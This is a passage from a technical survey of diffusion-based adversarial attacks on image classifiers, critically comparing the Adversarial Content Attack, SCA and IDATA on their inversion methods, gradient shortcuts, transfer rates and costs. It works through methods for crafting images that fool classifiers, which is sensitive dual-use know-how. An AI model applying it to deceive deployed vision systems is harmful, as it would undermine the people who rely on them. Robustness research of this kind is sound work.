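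The argument for naturalness also has a gap. With small enough steps, DDIM is reversible, so every latent corresponds to some initial noise, including the latent of a grainy or garbled picture. An image can therefore come from the sampler and still look unnatural. The sampler normally produces natural pictures because it starts from typical Gaussian noise, and an attacker can leave the typical region without changing any single value much. For a 512-by-512 image, the initial noise has 16,384 values with a standard deviation of about 1, so the average of genuine noise has a standard deviation of about 0.008. Raising every value by 0.1, the most this attack allows, would shift the average by almost 13 standard deviations. The attack doesn't raise every value, but the example shows that a small bound on each value is a weak guarantee that the noise stays typical.

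Chen and colleagues assume that a very small change to the noise leaves the image consistent with the original. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that shares several authors with the first, shows examples in which it doesn't. The unchanged inverted noise regenerated the photograph almost exactly. With a little random noise added, the image no longer matched the photograph well, and with adversarial noise the match was worse.

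### Image Latent Mapping

The first of the attack's two stages, Image Latent Mapping, finds the initial noise for a photograph. The public code for *Adversarial Content Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses version 1.4 of Stable Diffusion and enlarges the photograph to 512 by 512 pixels. BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images, generates the prompt when asked for a detailed description. The attacker therefore doesn't have to write captions, and the prompt can mention the background as well as the main object.

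The program then runs DDIM inversion for 50 steps at a guidance scale of 1 and stores the latents. It uses null-text inversion to prepare for denoising at a guidance scale of 7.5, with up to ten optimization iterations for each step's embedding, or 500 in total. If the error is small enough before the tenth iteration, it goes to the next step.

This stage turns the photograph into an initial noise $z_T$, one encoded caption and 50 tuned embeddings. An attacker could in principle change any of these, and the embeddings contain almost three million numbers, far more than the noise. Chen and colleagues leave the embeddings alone because they keep the reconstruction accurate, and the caption because it preserves the meaning. They change the noise because they think it carries most of the information about the image.

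### Adversarial Latent Optimization

The second stage searches for a change $\delta$ to the noise. Let $\Omega$ stand for the 50 denoising steps, with the caption and embeddings fixed, and let $D$ be the decoder. The altered image is $x'=D(\Omega(z_T+\delta))$, and the attack tries to solve

$$\max_\delta\; J(x',y)-\beta\,d(x',x)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\kappa.$$

Here $J$ is the surrogate's cross-entropy, as in DiffAttack, and $d$ measures the distance between the altered image and the photograph. The weight $\beta$ and the bound $\kappa$ are both 0.1. The attack is unrestricted in that it bounds the noise but not the pixels.

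In the paper, $d$ is the mean squared error, but Chen and colleagues' public code uses the plain Euclidean distance between the two images, after shrinking them and rescaling their colours for the surrogate. This matters a little because the pull back towards the photograph grows with distance under the squared error but stays constant under the plain distance. Both versions compare the image with the photograph itself, so this term, unlike DiffAttack's structure loss, can counteract errors from the inversion.

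At each of the ten iterations, the program regenerates the image, computes a gradient $\nabla$ of the objective and adds it to a running total:

$$g_k=\mu\,g_{k-1}+\frac{\nabla}{\|\nabla\|_1},\qquad \delta_k=\Pi_\kappa\big(\delta_{k-1}+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g_k)\big).$$

The first formula applies momentum, as MI-FGSM does. Dividing by $\|\nabla\|_1$, the sum of the gradient's absolute values, gives every iteration equal weight, and because $\mu$ is 1, earlier gradients keep their full weight in the total. The sign function then keeps only the direction of each value's change, so each value moves by the step size $\eta$, 0.04, whether its gradient is tiny or large. The projection $\Pi_\kappa$ limits each value's total change to 0.1.

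A value that the attack pushes upwards at every step reaches 0.04, then 0.08. The third step would take it to 0.12, but the projection limits it to 0.10. It stays there unless its momentum changes sign, in which case it takes five steps to reach the lower limit of −0.10. Most of the ten iterations therefore serve to determine which values should be at the upper limit and which at the lower one. If all 16,384 values reach a limit, the change has a length of 12.8, about a tenth of the length of the noise.

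The program tests ten versions of the noise, beginning with the unaltered one, and returns the last version that the surrogate misclassified. If the surrogate misclassified none of them, the program returns the noise after the tenth update.

#### Colours outside the valid range

Changing the noise can push colour values outside the range from 0 to 1. A saved image can't contain such values, so the surrogate might score a picture that differs from the one the attacker eventually delivers. Chen and colleagues pass the image through a function that leaves valid values alone and squeezes the others back. The formula printed in the paper would turn values above 1 into values close to 0, so that overexposed white became black, but their code contains the version they evidently intended:

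$$\varrho(v)=\begin{cases}\tanh(1000v)/10000 & v<0\\ v & 0\le v\le 1\\ \big(10000+\tanh(1000(v-1))\big)/10001 & v>1.\end{cases}$$

A value of 1.2 becomes 1, and a value of −0.2 becomes −0.0001, which is close enough to zero. This is called differentiable boundary processing because, unlike ordinary clipping, it has a nonzero slope outside the range. But for a value only 0.01 beyond the limit, the slope is already below one billionth, so the pixel contributes practically nothing to the gradient. Ordinary clipping would probably work about as well, and most of the benefit likely comes from giving the surrogate a valid image.

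The paper's ablation, an experiment that adds or removes components to see what each contributes, covers only momentum and boundary processing. Momentum improved transfer, and adding boundary processing improved it further. Chen and colleagues present the results as a bar chart without numerical values, so the size of each gain is hard to state. They don't vary the caption, the distance term or the most questionable part of the attack, the method for computing the gradient.

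### The skip gradient

The gradient that the attack needs relates the loss to the initial noise. By the chain rule, it is

$$\nabla_{z_T}L=M^\top h,\qquad h=\frac{\partial L}{\partial \bar z_0},\qquad M=\frac{\partial \bar z_0}{\partial z_1}\,\frac{\partial z_1}{\partial z_2}\cdots\frac{\partial z_{T-1}}{\partial z_T},$$

where $\bar z_0$ is the latent at the end of denoising. The vector $h$ is cheap, since it only involves the decoder and the surrogate. The matrix $M$ describes how each value of the final latent responds to each value of the noise. A computer doesn't have to write out all of its 268 million entries, but ordinary backpropagation does have to keep the internal values of the network from all 50 steps, and Chen and colleagues ran out of memory. DiffAttack avoids the problem by having only five steps.

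Their solution, the skip gradient, replaces $M$ with a single number. They solve the noising formula for $z_0$ and treat the noise $\epsilon$ in it as fixed, so the derivative is

$$\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial z_t}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}.$$

At Stable Diffusion's noisiest step, the signal level is about 0.0047, and its inverse square root is about 14.58. The attack can use $14.58\,h$ as its gradient instead of backpropagating through the denoising network.

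But $\epsilon$ isn't fixed during denoising. The network predicts it from the latent, so a change to the latent changes the prediction. *AdvLogo* (2024), a paper on patches that fool object detectors, makes the same simplification for all steps after the first and states explicitly that the predicted noise has to stay constant. Then each DDIM step multiplies a change to the latent by $\sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}/\alpha_t}$, and the product over all steps again telescopes to about $1/\sqrt{\alpha_T}$.

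The condition can fail badly. Suppose the attacker adds 0.1 to one value of the initial noise. If the network's noise prediction doesn't change, its first estimate of the clean latent moves by 1.46, which is more than the usual spread of values in a latent. But the latent is almost pure noise at this point, so a well-trained network should attribute most of any addition to noise. If its prediction rises by 0.095, the estimate moves by only about 0.08. Taken literally, a constant of 14.58 would also mean that the permitted changes wreck the picture completely, which they usually don't.

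Fortunately for the attack, the size of the constant makes no difference. The program divides each gradient by the sum of its absolute values, and for any positive constant $\rho$,

$$\frac{\rho h}{\|\rho h\|_1}=\frac{h}{\|h\|_1}.$$

The constant 14.58 cancels before the sign function discards the remaining scale, so replacing it with 1 or 1,000 would produce the same images. Chen and colleagues' code omits the constant. It runs the 50 denoising steps without recording gradients, computes $h$ at the final latent and applies the update to the initial noise.

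The real assumption is therefore about direction. If raising a particular value of the final latent would increase the loss, the attack raises the same value of the initial noise and expects the denoiser to pass the change through. To first order, an update $\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(h)$ changes the objective by

$$\eta\,h^\top M\,\mathrm{sign}(h).$$

The attack makes progress when this quantity is positive. This requires only that the useful effects outweigh the harmful ones, so not every value has to pass straight through the denoiser. A multiple of the identity matrix would satisfy the condition perfectly.

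The attack's update might not raise the objective if the denoiser moves content around. Suppose a latent has two values and $h=(3,-1)$, so the attack raises the first noise value and lowers the second. If denoising swaps their positions, the final latent changes by $\eta(-1,1)$ and the objective falls by $4\eta$. An update using the exact gradient would account for the swap and raise the objective by $4\eta$. Real denoising doesn't simply swap values, but its attention layers link every region to the others, and the noisiest steps determine the picture's layout.

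### Evidence about the skip gradient

Chen and colleagues test the skip gradient only as part of the complete attack. The surrogate misclassifies 87.7% to 93.1% of the images made to fool it, so the updates evidently work to some degree. But small random changes to the noise also alter the picture, and the attack makes several attempts to find a version that fools the surrogate. Some of the success might therefore not depend on the direction of the skip gradient. The paper doesn't include the obvious control, which is to make random changes of the same size to the noise, with the same number of attempts. Nor does it compare the skip gradient with the exact gradient.

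A similar shortcut works well when the denoising is short. *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability* (2023) describes Diff-PGD, an attack that changes the pixels of an image within a bound, adds noise and denoises for two or three steps. Treating the derivative of the denoising as a constant cut the running time for two steps from 8 seconds per image to 4, and memory use from about 18 gigabytes to 4. The attack still fooled its surrogate on 98.8% to 100% of images. However, two or three steps leave most of an image intact, so the direction of a change is much more likely to survive than over 50 steps from nearly pure noise.

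Jiang and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. Their attack, APA, first fine-tunes the diffusion model to reproduce the photograph and then changes the inverted noise. One version uses the skip gradient, and the other computes the exact gradient with checkpointing. Checkpointing stores only some intermediate results and recomputes the rest when needed, which uses less memory but takes longer.

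Over four surrogate models, the exact version's success rate on unseen classifiers averaged 11.9 points higher than the skip gradient's. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the average was 88.0%, compared with 75.3% for the skip gradient. The exact version's images didn't differ more from the originals, with an LPIPS of 0.23 against 0.25. On ResNet-50 itself the two versions were practically equal, at 99.7% and 99.6%, so the skip gradient weakened this attack only on other models.

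The exact version used 10 sampler steps and the skip-gradient version used 50, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient method. Jiang and colleagues found that the exact version transferred best at 10 steps and worse with more, which they attribute to errors in very long chains of gradients. Part of the 11.9 points could therefore come from the shorter schedule. Running the skip gradient at 10 steps would separate the effect of the gradient method from that of the step count.

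An attacker can also estimate the gradient without backpropagating through the network. *SCA* (2024), a later inversion-based attack, tries small random changes, measures each one's effect on the loss and averages the results. This method doesn't need the assumption about direction, but its estimate becomes exact only with infinitely many, infinitely small changes.

### Transfer to other classifiers

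Chen and colleagues made adversarial versions of the 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images with each of four surrogate models and tested them on six convolutional networks and four transformers. On average, these ten classifiers mislabeled 6.8% of the original photographs and 7.4% after inversion and regeneration without an attack, so reconstruction errors account for almost none of the results.

Chen and colleagues compare their attack with earlier unrestricted attacks. One bends the image (ADef), one changes its texture (tAdv) and several change its colours, including SAE, ColorFool and Natural Color Fool. None is a strong pixel attack like those DiffAttack was compared with. Jiang and colleagues later partly filled this gap by adding a version of Diff-PGD with momentum, which perturbs the pixels and then passes the image through a diffusion model.

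The table gives attack success rates in percent. The first three columns of figures are averages over the nine classifiers other than the surrogate, and the last is the Adversarial Content Attack's success rate on the surrogate.

| Surrogate model | Adversarial Content Attack | Natural Color Fool | Diff-PGD with momentum | Adversarial Content Attack on the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileViT-S | 56.9 | 40.9 | 40.9 | 89.8 |
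| MobileNet-v2 | 54.4 | 40.3 | 50.0 | 93.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 59.5 | 41.9 | 57.5 | 88.3 |
| ViT-B | 58.7 | 35.4 | 44.1 | 87.7 |

The Adversarial Content Attack beats Natural Color Fool by 14 to 23 points. Natural Color Fool was the strongest earlier unrestricted attack on three of the surrogates, while SAE was slightly ahead of it on ViT-B, with 36.2%. The Adversarial Content Attack also beats Diff-PGD with momentum, by about 15 points on the two surrogates with transformer layers, MobileViT-S and ViT-B, but by only 2 to 4 points on the convolutional networks.

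As with DiffAttack, the averages hide differences between architectures. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Diff-PGD with momentum fools the closely related ResNet-152 more often than the Adversarial Content Attack does (78.9% against 61.7%), but it does far worse on the transformer Swin-B (26.5% against 51.9%). Natural Color Fool is also competitive on some convolutional networks. Its success rate on MobileNet-v2 is 71.2%, compared with 69.3% for the Adversarial Content Attack, but only 19.8% on Swin-B. The Adversarial Content Attack's large lead in the paper comes mostly from classifiers on which the colour attacks work badly.

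Across all 36 combinations of a surrogate and a different target, the Adversarial Content Attack's success rate ranges only from 48.6% to 69.3%, while Natural Color Fool's ranges from 19.1% to 71.2%. Inception-v3 mislabels 56.6% to 61.6% of the Adversarial Content Attack's images, whichever surrogate the attacker uses. This consistency would be expected if the changes affected features that all the classifiers share, as the manifold argument implies. It would also be expected if the attack had turned some of the objects into something else, because every good classifier would then no longer assign the original label.

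### Full and shallow inversion compared

Both 2023 attacks use null-text inversion on the way to an altered latent, but they differ in nearly everything else.

| | Adversarial Content Attack | DiffAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Inversion depth | 50 of 50 steps | 5 of 20 steps |
| Prompt | automatic caption | category name |
| Guidance scale during denoising | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Values in the latent | 16,384 | 3,136 |
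| Largest change to a value | 0.1, by projection | about 0.3, from the optimizer's settings |
| Protection for the image | distance from the photograph | self-attention maps |
| Gradient through denoising | a constant | exact |
| Attack iterations | 10 | 30 |

The Adversarial Content Attack is no gentler than DiffAttack, even though it sets a smaller limit on the change to each value. It changes the noise before the picture has any visible layout, and those changes then pass through every denoising step. DiffAttack changes a latent that still contains most of the picture. In the DiffAttack paper, Chen and colleagues found that even a halfway inversion was too deep.

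The two protective terms also differ in what they allow. Distance from the photograph penalizes any change in colour value, even a harmless change of shade, but does not specifically protect shapes, while DiffAttack's self-attention maps protect shapes and largely ignore colour. Adversarial Content Attack would have trouble using attention maps, even though it starts from full noise, where layout is most at risk. A loss on the maps needs a gradient through the denoising network, and the skip gradient ignores that network.

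The published figures do not show that full inversion transfers better than DiffAttack, an advantage that might have justified its risks. DiffAttack's remaining accuracies correspond to average success rates of 60.8% from ResNet-50, 59.5% from MobileNet-v2 and 67.8% from ViT-B. The Adversarial Content Attack reaches 59.5%, 54.4% and 58.7% from the same surrogates. The comparison is rough because the target classifiers differ, and those used for DiffAttack make more mistakes on unaltered images (10.6% against 6.8%). Even allowing for that, DiffAttack does about as well from the two convolutional surrogates and better from ViT-B.

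## More faithful and deeper inversion: SCA and IDATA

Two later attacks address weaknesses in inversion. SCA (Semantic-Consistent Unrestricted Adversarial Attack) is meant to stop inversion errors from altering the image. IDATA reduces the memory needed to backpropagate through denoising, so an attacker can invert more deeply and still compute an exact gradient.

*SCA* argues that an approximate inversion does not find the latent that corresponds to the photograph, so even a small change to the latent it does find can transform the image. In one of its examples, an earlier attack removes the woman from a photograph of a woman in a sled with a man standing beside her.

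There is little evidence that inversion errors cause such failures. In the Adversarial Content Attack paper, Chen and colleagues found that inversion and regeneration alone barely raised the classifiers' error rates and left NIMA, an automatic quality rating, at 5.15. The failures appear only after the attack changes the noise. Chen and colleagues suspect that the automatic captions contribute to them, because some describe the photograph poorly.

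SCA's inversion may help because it stores much of the picture in places that the attack doesn't change. Exact inversion alone wouldn't necessarily help, since the picture could still be very sensitive to changes in the noise.

### DDPM inversion

DDIM puts everything about the picture into the initial noise. The older sampler, DDPM, adds new noise at every step:

$$z_{t-1}=\mu_t(z_t)+\sigma_t n_t.$$

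Here $\mu_t(z_t)$ is the part the sampler computes from the network's prediction, $n_t$ is an array of random noise called a noise map, and $\sigma_t$ sets the strength of that noise. With $T$ steps, the picture depends on the initial noise and up to $T$ noise maps.

Huberman-Spiegelglas, Kulikov and Michaeli (2023), in *An Edit Friendly DDPM Noise Space*, showed how to find noise maps that reproduce a given photograph. Their method first makes a noisy copy of the clean latent for each step, with independent noise $\tilde\epsilon_t$ each time:

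$$z_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\tilde\epsilon_t.$$

It then solves the sampler's equation for the noise map that leads from each copy to the next:

$$n_t=\frac{z_{t-1}-\mu_t(z_t)}{\sigma_t}.$$

Both latents are known before the network runs, which avoids the circularity of DDIM inversion. Suppose the clean value is 1.0, the signal levels are 0.8 and 0.9, and the two random draws are 0.6 and −0.8. The noisier copy is then 1.163 and the cleaner one 0.696. If the network predicts noise of 0.5 at the noisier copy, $\mu_t$ is 1.102 and $\sigma_t$ is 0.236, so the noise map must be −1.72 to give $1.102 + 0.236\times(-1.72) = 0.696$. A bad prediction would have changed the noise map, but the step would still have ended at 0.696. The method therefore reproduces the latent up to rounding, although the autoencoder's error remains.

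Many sets of noise maps reproduce the same photograph, but some are much more useful for editing than others. When Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues kept the noise maps from ordinary DDPM sampling and changed the prompt, the structure of the picture changed too. The maps from their own method preserved most of the structure. Their method adds independent noise to each copy of the photograph, so consecutive copies are further apart than in ordinary sampling. The maps between them have to be larger and tend to point in opposite directions from one step to the next. The researchers attribute the better edits to these larger maps, which carry more of the image.

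*SCA* describes the noise maps as independent and normally distributed, but they are neither. Its attack changes the initial noise and keeps the prompt, unlike the edits that Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues tested. The inversion method could still help, since the attack changes only one of the arrays that determine the picture.

### The SCA attack

SCA replaces the DDPM sampler with DPM-Solver++, which bases each step on the network's predictions at two consecutive latents and needs only 10 to 20 steps. It computes the noise maps in the same way, except that the mean becomes $\mu_t(z_t,z_{t+1},C)$. The prompt $C$ is a long caption from LLaVA-NeXT, a language model that accepts images. The caption guides both inversion and generation, which is the semantic guidance in the attack's name.

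Let $\Omega$ now stand for the new sampler. The attack searches for

$$\max_\delta J(x',y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le0.1,\qquad x'=D\big(\Omega(z_T+\delta,\,n_1,\dots,n_T,\,C)\big).$$

SCA keeps the noise maps and the caption fixed. It uses the same bound, step size, momentum and ten iterations as the Adversarial Content Attack, but drops the term that penalizes distance from the photograph. *SCA* argues that penalizing pixel distance does little to preserve meaning and makes the optimization harder.

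SCA also replaces the skip gradient with an estimate from random probes. If $h$ is the gradient of the loss at the sampler's output, the estimate is

$$\nabla_{z_T}J\approx\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^\top\,\frac{\Omega(z_T+s\,u_i)-\Omega(z_T)}{s}\right)u_i.$$

Each $u_i$ is a random direction and $s$ is a small distance. A direction gets a positive weight if it raises the loss and a negative weight if it lowers it. This method avoids storing the network's internal values, but every probe requires another run of the sampler.

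The estimate is also very noisy. With 16,384 values in the initial noise and 100 independent Gaussian probes, its cosine similarity with the true gradient would be only about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

### SCA compared with the Adversarial Content Attack

*SCA* reports average success rates 3 to 4 points higher than the Adversarial Content Attack's, but only *SCA*'s averages include the surrogate model. The table leaves the surrogate out for both attacks and gives success rates in percent, averaged over nine other classifiers.

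| Surrogate model | SCA | Adversarial Content Attack |
|---|---|---|
| MobileViT-S | 57.5 | 56.9 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 54.5 | 54.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 59.3 | 59.5 |
| ViT-B | 58.7 | 58.7 |

The two attacks therefore transfer equally well. SCA's images are much closer to the original photographs, with an LPIPS of 0.136 compared with 0.597 for the Adversarial Content Attack. Their features in CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, are also more similar to those of the originals (0.89 compared with 0.74). In one example, the Adversarial Content Attack changes the shape of a coffee cup and its surroundings, while SCA mainly changes the pattern in the foam.

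SCA changes the inversion, sampler, caption, gradient and loss all at once, so this comparison doesn't show whether the inversion caused the improvement. In a test of captions on an image of a coffee cup, the cup drifted away from the original with a brief BLIP-2 caption and stayed closer to it with a detailed one. Without any caption, the picture hardly changed and the attack failed. *SCA* attributes this failure to an overly strong semantic constraint, but an empty prompt contains no description to impose one. More likely, the noise maps keep the picture close to the original and guidance towards a caption amplifies the attack's changes, but one coffee cup is weak evidence for this.

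The choice of gradient had a large effect on transfer. With ViT-B as the surrogate, attacks using random probes fooled four other classifiers 56.7% of the time on average, compared with 23.5% for the skip gradient. The skip gradient may work worse here because SCA uses fewer steps and a different sampler. A third version, with no gradient estimate, reached only 6.9%, about the error rate on unaltered images. This is puzzling because the skip gradient's constant cancels when the program normalizes the gradient, so ignoring the sampler's derivative should give the same update as the skip gradient. The third version may instead have applied the classifier's loss directly to the noisy latent.

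*SCA* reports a time of 9.85 seconds per image on an A100, compared with 125.33 seconds for the Adversarial Content Attack. The second figure is probably not a new measurement, because it and the times for seven other attacks exactly match those in the Adversarial Content Attack paper. Chen and colleagues attribute 60.0 seconds of it to inversion and 65.33 to the attack itself. SCA avoids the slow null-text optimization and uses fewer sampler steps.

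That may not explain the whole difference. At the older program's speed, a ten-step run of the sampler would take about 1.3 seconds, so 9.85 seconds would allow only seven runs. Ten iterations need about 20 runs, even with one probe each, so SCA must run each step faster or stop early on many images. In either case, it probably uses few probes. Because the estimate is so noisy, random changes of the same size would again be a useful control.

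### Reversible steps

SCA avoids the memory problem by estimating the gradient. *IDATA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes the exact gradient and uses a reversible sampler, adapted from *EDICT*, to recompute the latents that ordinary backpropagation would store.

With its coefficients collected, a DDIM step has the form $z_{t-1}=a\,z_t+b\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$, where

$$a=\sqrt{\frac{\alpha_{t-1}}{\alpha_t}},\qquad b=\sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}-\sqrt{\frac{\alpha_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t)}{\alpha_t}}.$$

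This is hard to reverse because the noise prediction depends on the unknown latent $z_t$. EDICT keeps two copies of the latent, $z$ and $v$, and updates each with the noise predicted from the other. With the step number and prompt left out of the notation, one denoising step is

$$\begin{aligned}
z'&=a\,z_t+b\,\epsilon_\theta(v_t), & v'&=a\,v_t+b\,\epsilon_\theta(z'),\\
z_{t-1}&=p\,z'+(1-p)\,v', & v_{t-1}&=p\,v'+(1-p)\,z_{t-1}.
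\end{aligned}$$

The first line denoises the copies in turn, and the second mixes them slightly so that they don't drift apart. IDATA sets $p$ to 0.93. The inverse undoes the four operations in the opposite order:

$$\begin{aligned}
v'&=\frac{v_{t-1}-(1-p)\,z_{t-1}}{p}, & z'&=\frac{z_{t-1}-(1-p)\,v'}{p},\\
v_t&=\frac{v'-b\,\epsilon_\theta(z')}{a}, & z_t&=\frac{z'-b\,\epsilon_\theta(v_t)}{a}.
\end{aligned}$$

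Substituting the denoising formulas into the inverse shows that everything cancels:

$$\begin{aligned}
\frac{p\,v'+(1-p)z_{t-1}-(1-p)z_{t-1}}{p}&=v', & \frac{p\,z'+(1-p)v'-(1-p)v'}{p}&=z',\\
\frac{a\,v_t+b\,\epsilon_\theta(z')-b\,\epsilon_\theta(z')}{a}&=v_t, & \frac{a\,z_t+b\,\epsilon_\theta(v_t)-b\,\epsilon_\theta(v_t)}{a}&=z_t.
\end{aligned}$$

The program only has to run the network on an input it has already recovered. The same input gives the same prediction in both directions, so the program never has to invert the network.

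In practice, rounding limits the accuracy. Each mixing operation multiplies the difference between the copies by $p^2$, or about 0.865, and its inverse multiplies the difference by about 1.156. Over 20 steps, the inverse mixing alone magnifies a rounding error in that difference about 18 times, and over 50 steps about 1,400 times. *EDICT* therefore uses double-precision numbers.

With this precaution, EDICT reconstructed images as accurately as the autoencoder allowed. On 5,000 captioned photographs, with pixel values scaled to between −1 and 1, EDICT and the autoencoder alone both had a mean squared error of 0.015. Fifty-step DDIM inversion had an error of 0.030 without captions and 0.420 with captions and full guidance.

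A sampler that reverses exactly can still be inaccurate in other respects. *Rex* (2025), a paper on reversible samplers, notes that EDICT's error in a single step shrinks only in proportion to the step size. Smaller steps also mean more steps, so the total error may not shrink, and EDICT may not approach the path that DDIM approximates.

IDATA also does not reconstruct the photograph exactly. It inverts with a guidance scale of 0, which uses the empty prompt, and denoises with a scale of 1, which uses the category name. The two prompts give different noise predictions, so denoising does not exactly undo the inversion. Backpropagation retraces the denoising steps with the same prompt, so it can reverse them exactly. Reversibility therefore reduces IDATA's memory use but does not make its inversion more faithful.

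### Why memory stays constant

Ordinary backpropagation stores the network's activations (its internal values) from every denoising step, so memory use grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

With reversible steps, the program can denoise to the end and keep only the final pair of latents. It then recovers the previous pair, reruns that one step with its activations recorded, and passes the gradient back through it. It deletes those activations and repeats the process for the preceding step, so it never stores more than one step's activations, whether the attack has five steps or 50. The model weights, decoder and surrogate also take up memory, but their size doesn't depend on the number of steps.

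Pan and colleagues found that the reversible design reduced peak memory from 37.9 to 13.1 gigabytes. Dividing the 24.8 gigabytes saved by the roughly 19 extra steps whose activations the ordinary program stores gives about 1.3 gigabytes per step. At that rate, a full 50-step attack would need nearly 80 gigabytes without the reversible design.

Checkpointing, which Jiang and colleagues used to compute the exact gradient, could save nearly as much memory. For a 224-by-224 image, it would require storing 50 latents, which take up only about 0.6 megabytes in single precision. The reversible design avoids storing them but requires more computation.

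*End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance* (2023) had already used EDICT steps to optimize latents. *DITTO* (2024), a paper on music generation, discusses that work and compares the computation required. A checkpointed EDICT sampler needs four network evaluations per step, twice as many as an ordinary checkpointed sampler. Using EDICT's inverse instead of stored latents adds another two. Pan and colleagues compare their design only with a program that stores everything, so they don't show that an attacker needs reversible steps.

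### The low-frequency constraint

IDATA inverts the photograph through 20 of 50 steps and then changes only the coarse part of the latent. To separate coarse from fine, it uses the Haar wavelet transform, which divides each channel of the latent into blocks of two by two values. In its usual form, a block with values $q_1,\dots,q_4$ has the low-frequency coefficient

$$Y_L=\frac{q_1+q_2+q_3+q_4}{2},$$

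and three high-frequency coefficients that record the differences within the block. IDATA adds its change $\delta$ to $Y_L$, leaves the other three alone and transforms the result back. Each of the four values then rises by $\delta/2$.

The attack can therefore shift all the values in a block by the same amount but can't change the differences between them. Each latent value corresponds to an area of eight by eight pixels, so a block covers 16 by 16. The attack adjusts 784 numbers in each copy of the latent instead of 3,136. The 20 denoising steps that follow can still turn this coarse change into fine detail.

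Each of the optimizer's 20 iterations changes each coefficient by 0.01, so a coefficient can change by at most 0.2 and a latent value by at most 0.1, which happens to equal the Adversarial Content Attack's bound. The loss decreases when the surrogate makes mistakes on the images from both copies, and it includes a penalty of twice their LPIPS distance from the photograph. The final image comes from the first copy.

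Pan and colleagues chose low frequencies because these hold the overall shape and layout, which different classifiers are likely to rely on. When they rebuilt images from only the low-frequency part of a noisy latent, the main structure survived. The high-frequency part held local texture, which became less meaningful as the inversion got deeper. They expected the constraint to improve both transfer and appearance, but their ablation supports only the improvement in appearance.

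| Reversible steps | Low-frequency constraint | Success on other models (%) | LPIPS | Peak memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 67.1 | 0.162 | 37.9 |
| no | yes | 64.4 | 0.143 | 37.9 |
| yes | no | 67.3 | 0.159 | 13.1 |
| yes | yes | 65.0 | 0.138 | 13.1 |

The constraint lowers success by more than two points in both comparisons, but it also makes the images closer to the originals. It might still be worthwhile if an unconstrained attack with the same LPIPS transferred less well. Weakening the unconstrained attack until its LPIPS matched would test this. The reversible steps make almost no difference to success or appearance.

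### IDATA's results

Pan and colleagues used the same 11 classifiers as the DiffAttack paper. The table gives the average success rate, in percent, on the ten classifiers other than the surrogate. The published averages for Inception-v3 include the surrogate, so the figures here are recalculated without it.

| Surrogate model | IDATA | DiffAttack | Adversarial Content Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 62.7 | 60.9 | 60.5 |
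| Inception-v3 | 37.6 | 34.6 | 36.7 |
| Swin-B | 65.0 | 61.2 | 64.2 |
| Mixer-B | 56.6 | 53.1 | 55.2 |

IDATA transfers best from all four surrogates, but it beats the better of the other two attacks by less than two points each time. It also fools the surrogate itself more reliably, with 96.3% to 97.7% of images succeeding, compared with 83.1% to 96.8% for DiffAttack.

These results also compare full and shallow inversion on the same targets. The Adversarial Content Attack transfers two to three points better than DiffAttack from three surrogates and about equally well from ResNet-50. But its LPIPS is 0.378 to 0.390, nearly three times DiffAttack's 0.130 to 0.139. (These values are also well below the 0.597 in *SCA*, so the size of SCA's advantage depends on the test setup.)

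IDATA's images are slightly closer to the photographs than DiffAttack's. With Swin-B as the surrogate, IDATA has an LPIPS of 0.128, compared with 0.138 for DiffAttack, and an FID of 63.8, compared with 65.5. Part of the LPIPS advantage is expected because IDATA, unlike DiffAttack, minimizes LPIPS directly. The lower FID is better evidence, since neither attack optimizes it.

The pixel attacks in this comparison look weaker than they should. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, Pan and colleagues report that PI-FGSM has an average success rate of 32.6% on other models, at an LPIPS of 0.137. Chen and colleagues' DiffAttack paper reports 41.6% on the same classifiers, at an LPIPS of 0.368. At that higher success rate, PI-FGSM would beat IDATA when Inception-v3 is the surrogate, although with far more visible changes.

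IDATA's largest gain over DiffAttack is on birds. With SENet154 as the surrogate, where DiffAttack did badly, IDATA raises average success on the other two networks from 47.5% to 69.9%. On cars, with the same surrogate, it raises success from 65.1% to 71.5%. DiffAdvMAP, another diffusion attack, reached 67.7% on birds and 68.3% on cars, so IDATA's method isn't the only way to improve on DiffAttack. Pan and colleagues don't include NCF, the recolouring attack that did even better on the birds, in their comparison.

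Pan and colleagues chose an inversion depth of 20 steps because shallower inversions transferred less well and 24 steps exceeded their LPIPS limit of 0.14. They had already removed the memory limit, so the amount of visible change determined how deep the attack could go.

### Time and memory

The table gives the published costs of attacking one image. The programs ran on different hardware, so small differences mean little.

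| Attack | Graphics processor | Time (seconds) | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | RTX 3090 | 0.2 | 302 MB |
| S²I-FGSM | RTX 3090 | 5.5 | 305 MB |
| DiffAttack | RTX 3090 | 29.9 | 14,083 MB |
| Adversarial Content Attack | A100 | 125.3 | not reported |
| SCA | A100 | 9.85 | not reported |
| IDATA | not reported | not reported | 13.1 GB |

DiffAttack takes about 150 times as long as MI-FGSM and uses 47 times as much memory. For the 1,000 test images, DiffAttack needs more than eight hours and MI-FGSM about three minutes. The Adversarial Content Attack would need almost 35 hours, although Chen and colleagues estimated that a faster sampler could in theory cut its time to about six seconds per image.

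IDATA uses slightly less memory than DiffAttack even though it backpropagates through 20 steps instead of five, but it is probably slower. At *DITTO*'s rate of six network evaluations per reversible step, 20 iterations of 20 steps would require about 2,400 evaluations. DiffAttack's optimization needs about 600, because it runs 30 iterations of five steps and makes two predictions for each of two latents at every step.

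## Changing the latent at every denoising step: HAM

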